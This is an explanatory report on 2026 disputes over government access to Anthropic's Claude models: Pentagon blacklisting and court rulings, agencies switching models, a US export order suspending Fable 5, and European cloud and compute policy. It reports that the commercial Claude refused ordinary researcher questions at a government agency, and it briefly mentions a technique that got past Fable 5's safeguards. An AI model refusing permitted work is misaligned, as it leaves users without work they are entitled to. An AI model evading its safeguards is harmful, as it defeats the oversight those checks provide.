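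Anthropic also had enough money to wait for the courts to rule. According to thezvi, it had $131 billion in cash when it published its prospectus in October. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, although one of the two designations was still in force.

Punishing a supplier also hurts the government, because its contractors have to remove a product that works. The government may still gain if other suppliers become less willing to refuse it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. That example could also drive suppliers away. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. A company considering a long clearance process will now have to allow for that risk, since being blacklisted would make much of its spending worthless.

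### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Claude. On 27 February the General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Claude on USAi, its shared platform for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it hadn't done so before. Teams at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had to pause work that used Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. An employee who uses Claude to summarise documents can change models in an afternoon, but programs built around Claude take longer to switch.

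On 5 March the Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a later deadline, 30 September, for ending all activities related to Anthropic. In November, Michael said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the things Anthropic had refused to do. His statement doesn't rule out other uses.

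OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had accepted lawful use, but that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI kept control of its safety software. In a leaked memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording a few days earlier.

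On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, to put AI on its classified networks. It said it wanted to avoid becoming locked in to one vendor. Some of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the Pentagon has fewer models to choose from than the list suggests. It also still had to test each model and build it into existing systems, but it was in a much better position than in February.

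The government returned to Anthropic when it wanted something hard to find elsewhere. In April, after Lin temporarily blocked the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing software weaknesses. Michael called it "a separate national security moment".

### Two courts reached different conclusions

The Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic, which had to challenge them in different courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, passed in 2018, refers to "any person" rather than an adversary.

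In August Lin ruled that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as the first law defines it, that the government had punished the company for its public statements, and that it should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. She added that the Pentagon could still choose any AI vendor it liked. Soon afterwards, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

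The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations, even if the company can't change the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

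Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use of Claude in the operation at issue. But the appeals judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and many people could die if a model refused an order during combat.

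The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the difference between the two laws doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that it was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term. If the appeals court is right, a supplier that insists on limiting how the military uses its product can lose more than the sale. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

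By late November Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the first designation, while the second remained in force. Contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

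### Federal rules against lock-in

The US government already had rules meant to stop agencies from depending on one AI supplier. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued memorandum M-25-22. In it, OMB told agencies to write contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere, make prices clear and settle who owns what the work produces. Vendors can't train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. The rules apply to new purchases from about October 2025.

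They don't apply to AI used as part of a national security system, so they didn't cover the networks where the Pentagon had the fewest alternatives. The Pentagon could have written similar terms into its own contracts, but a right to move data wouldn't have helped other suppliers get cleared any faster.

A model like Claude or GPT-6 Astra is also less portable than a database. An agency normally can't take the model with it when it switches suppliers, because the developer owns the model and keeps its internal settings secret. The agency can take its documents, its instructions to the model and the tests it uses to check the answers. Every few months, it could use those tests to check a second model on a sample of its work and find out how much would break if it switched.

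Later rules have dealt more with how models behave and what the government may do with them. A December 2025 OMB memorandum requires contracts for language models to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would allow the government to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. The clause would give agencies more freedom in how they use each model they buy, but could leave them with fewer suppliers if some developers refused it.

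### A year of AI for a dollar

The GSA has also negotiated very low prices for civilian agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year of their assistants for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. These prices can't cover computing costs, so the companies presumably expect to earn the money back later from renewals or other products.

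Suppose several suppliers would each provide an assistant for 60 a year, and one offers the first year free. If switching suppliers later would cost the agency 30, the first supplier can charge up to 210 for the next three years before the agency leaves. The agency then pays at most 210 over four years, less than the 240 it would have paid under a four-year contract at the normal price. But if switching would cost 90, the supplier can charge up to 270, which leaves the agency worse off than under the four-year contract.

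The offer therefore helps the agency only if moving costs less than the discount saves. Agencies can easily misjudge this, because the saving appears in this year's budget while the cost of moving grows as staff build more tools around one assistant. Federal agencies tended to stay with their existing suppliers in the mainframe era too. The GSA could reduce the risk by asking for a maximum renewal price before it accepts an offer.

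The GSA accepted offers from several companies at about the same time, which makes dependence on one of them less likely. An agency could try four assistants for less than $3 in fees, although training staff and checking security would cost far more. USAi made comparison easier by offering models from different developers in one place. It probably also helped agencies keep working when the GSA removed Claude.

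Smaller developers may find it harder to compete with these prices. A start-up that needs $500,000 from its first government customer can't match a $1 offer from a company with billions in the bank. If it gives up on government work, agencies will have fewer suppliers to choose from when the introductory offers end.

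## Europe and Britain: public compute and rules on leaving a cloud provider

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude, but in June 2026 customers outside the United States lost access to Anthropic's two best models because of a decision by a government other than their own. Switching between American suppliers gives limited protection against this, so European and British officials can also consider making it cheaper to leave a cloud provider or paying for computing capacity of their own.

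### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models kept working.

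The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it immediately needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that officials had earlier discussed banning foreigners from working on such models, but never included the idea in a draft of President Trump's June order on AI.

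The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. Someone who types a question into Claude also never receives the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The same regulations don't count giving a foreigner in the US a compiled program as an export, although a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens a reply Commerce could make, that a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. One company sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

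The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers and investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique revealed only minor software flaws, which weaker models could also find.

On 26 June Commerce let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the US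 government earlier access to important new models, and computing power to test them. Foreign customers had no part in settling these terms.

The British MP Al Carns said British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The model had been public for only three days, so it can't have been essential to many of them. Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams that had planned for the loss of any supplier barely noticed, while everyone else scrambled.

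### Several suppliers, one government

On the day Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners, which the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and said this shouldn't become normal practice (Engadget, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). Commerce had cleared a wide release by 8 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

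For the last few days of June, an ordinary European customer with contracts with both companies therefore couldn't use the newest model from either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were still available, so the customer lost some quality but could keep working. OpenAI's limit also affected most Americans.

Suppose each American supplier has a 4% chance of a long outage in any year for reasons of its own, and there is a 2% chance that the US government restricts all of them at once. A European company with one American supplier then has about a 6% chance of losing its service that year. A second American supplier reduces this to about 2.2%, but a third reduces it only to 2.0%. If the third supplier is instead outside American control, with the same 4% risk, the chance of losing all three at once falls below 0.1%.

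The US government could do this again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the June letter hadn't needed approval from other departments. He said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't cooperate with the government before release, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Making it cheaper to leave

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the results of its cloud computing inquiry in July 2025. Amazon's AWS and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google, the next largest, received 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The CMA found technical barriers to moving and fees for transferring data out, although the low switching rate could also mean that customers were satisfied.

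The CMA's other main complaint was that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more to offer products such as Windows Server on their clouds than it charged for the same products on Azure. Many companies depend on these products, so a customer could pay more after leaving Azure even if a rival's computers were cheaper. Microsoft rejected the findings and said the market was highly competitive.

The inquiry imposed no remedies. It recommended that the CMA consider investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a designation that would let the CMA set rules for each company. The CMA planned to take up the recommendation in early 2026. Such an investigation can last nine months, and any remedy requires further work.

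The European Union's Data Act, a general law whose main rules have applied since 12 September 2025, lets cloud customers start switching providers with at most two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if a faster move isn't technically possible, and must keep the customer's data available for at least 30 days after that. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge no more than the switch costs it, and after that it can't charge for switching. It can still recover the cost of transferring data for a customer that uses two clouds at the same time.

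For basic computing and storage, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results on the new service. It doesn't have to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter rules for more custom services under older contracts.

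That month the Commission also began investigating whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. Neither met the Act's usual size tests for cloud services. A third investigation is examining whether the Act suits cloud computing. The Commission aimed to finish the first two in about 12 months, and a newly designated gatekeeper has six months to comply. If the Commission took the full year, new duties wouldn't start before about May 2027.

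### Why a large AI developer gains little

Transfer fees matter most to ordinary cloud customers. A company that spends $200,000 a year on cloud services and stores 500 terabytes would pay $25,000 to move its data at $0.05 a gigabyte, or an eighth of its annual bill. A lab with 10,000 terabytes of training data would pay $500,000 at the same rate. That is less than 0.005% of Anthropic's minimum annual payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion.

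Spending commitments make it harder for a large developer to switch cloud providers. The Data Act gives customers a right to switch, but it still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Regulators might object to a penalty so high that no customer could leave, though it is unclear how high that would have to be. The CMA examined agreements that give customers a discount for committing to spend a set amount, and did not find that they harmed competition.

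The rules also don't increase the supply of spare chips or remove the need to rewrite software. A lab that moves from Amazon's Trainium chips to Nvidia's needs new kernels, and a right to equivalent results doesn't oblige Amazon to write them. The Data Act protects customers in the EU, so it doesn't cover an American lab training in Texas.

Smaller European developers may benefit more. If they rent standard Nvidia chips by the month, they have few commitments and little software to rewrite, so data transfer can be a larger part of the cost of moving. The rules should also help a bank or hospital move its records to a cloud that offers a better AI model. But if it moves from AWS to Google, its provider is still subject to the US government.

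### Public computers in Europe and Britain

The second remedy is to own the computers. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, European countries and private partners, buys supercomputers for shared use. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories" in 16 EU countries, which combine access to these machines with technical help. The EU also planned four or five much larger "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and proposed a €20 billion fund to support them. Companies and governments submitted 76 proposals in response to an early call that required no financial commitment.

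Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource, which began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. In January 2025 the government said it would expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030.

| System | AI chips | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 from Nvidia | €500 million |
| LUMI, Finland | about 12,000 from AMD | about €200 million |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 from Nvidia | £225 million |
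| Dawn, Cambridge | about 1,000 from Intel | not comparable |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | €3–5 billion |
| Anthropic's Trainium 2 capacity, as Amazon expected it by the end of 2025 | more than 1 million from Amazon | rented |

The costs aren't strictly comparable, because some include buildings or several years of electricity. The chips also differ in speed. Each of JUPITER's is about one and a half times as fast as a Trainium 2, so a million Trainium 2 chips have roughly 28 times JUPITER's theoretical speed. Britain's twentyfold expansion would reach about a fifth of what those million chips provide. Anthropic's lease from the British company Nscale covers about 460 megawatts, while Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts.

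European and British researchers can apply to use these machines for free. EuroHPC also gives free computing time to start-ups and small companies, with a fast route for projects of up to about 50,000 chip-hours. With that much time, a company could run 100 chips for three weeks and adapt an existing model to a new language or medical speciality. Larger projects have to compete for time, and a company can't build a business serving millions of customers on a machine it shares with researchers.

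### What they could replace

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. If JUPITER ran at 40% of its theoretical speed and did nothing else, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in under a month, but one the size of Grok 4's would take about 20 months. By then the model would be far behind the frontier. Public compute is therefore not a credible alternative for frontier training, even if officials turned away every other user.

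A gigafactory would have several times as many chips, probably newer and faster ones, and might train a Grok 4 in a few months. But developers will have moved on to newer models by the time the first gigafactory opens, and Anthropic's bill for the year to September 2027 is about three times the proposed €20 billion fund. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough power generation, and that the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind".

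Running a finished model is a more realistic use. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so no supplier can switch it off. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes, so 16 chips could hold the model with room for users' requests, and the whole machine could run about 340 copies. That might support essential public services during a shutdown, but not a whole economy.

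The best open-weight models come mostly from China, so relying on them creates a different dependence. A Chinese developer can't withdraw a model that Europe has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. Governments would also need to check the model for hidden faults. Still, Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests, so it was already a good enough alternative for that kind of work.

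The same computers can support research and safety evaluation, which usually need far less capacity than training a frontier model. However, testing an unreleased model still requires the developer's permission.

Nearly all the AI chips in these machines come from American companies. The Biden administration planned to cap sales of advanced chips to many countries, including Poland and more than a dozen other EU members, but the Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025. Buying the hardware still gives more protection than renting a model. Fable 5 stopped within hours in June 2026. If Washington had blocked chip sales that month instead, JUPITER would have kept running, and Europe would have had time to respond before it needed spare parts or the next generation of chips.

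### Build capacity or buy access

Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment" for AI, with European countries investing jointly in models, chips and efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen says Europe needs several developers of its own, because companies may stop publishing open-weight models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't think Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He proposes securing access to such models through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats.

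The strongest argument for domestic capacity is that it insures against a shutdown. Suppose a health service gains 100 a week from an American model, after paying for it, and would gain 60 from a domestic one. The domestic model is too poor an outside option to lower the American price. But if the American model were shut down for two and a half weeks, the domestic one would reduce the loss from 250 to 100. If this happened once every five years, the saving of 150 would average 30 a year. If an older American model worth 90 a week stayed available, as happened in June, the domestic one would add nothing.

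The fallback would therefore help mainly in a crisis worse than the one Europe has seen. To stay ready, it would also need regular customers, but many European companies prefer the best product. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* notes that Thales and Telefónica both made cloud agreements with American providers in May 2026. Governments could give a domestic supplier a guaranteed share of routine public work, much as the US Air Force paid extra to keep two engine makers.

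Access contracts cost less at first, but the supplier's government can override them, a weakness that Röttger's proposal only partly addresses. Anthropic stopped serving foreigners because the law required it to, and no promise to a European customer would have changed that. Europe would need a commitment from the US government, and a threat to enforce it. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC needs to produce advanced chips, so Europe could threaten to withhold the machines. But doing so would also hurt ASML and reduce Europe's own supply of chips, so Washington might not believe the threat.

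A better contract would put a copy of the model on computers the European customer controls, as the Pentagon had with Claude. The developer would worry about theft, and the US would probably have to license the export, since Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model that export law covers most clearly. The US might grant a license for a close ally such as Britain. Public computers would then be useful even to a government that had given up on training its own models, because it would need a secure place to run its copy.

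Governments could also buy together. If testing and approving a second supplier costs €2 million, 27 countries acting separately would spend €54 million, and some smaller ones might decide not to do it. A joint buyer would pay once and could offer suppliers a much larger order. It should still split that order and include at least one supplier or open-weight model outside American control, to reduce the risk that all the countries lose service at once.

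The EU's joint purchase of Covid-19 vaccines is a warning for joint AI contracts. In 2021 AstraZeneca fell far behind on its deliveries and the Commission sued. By 2023, member states had more Pfizer doses on order than they needed and had to pay a fee to cancel some. A joint AI contract should let governments reduce their orders as prices fall, though they may have to accept a smaller discount in return.
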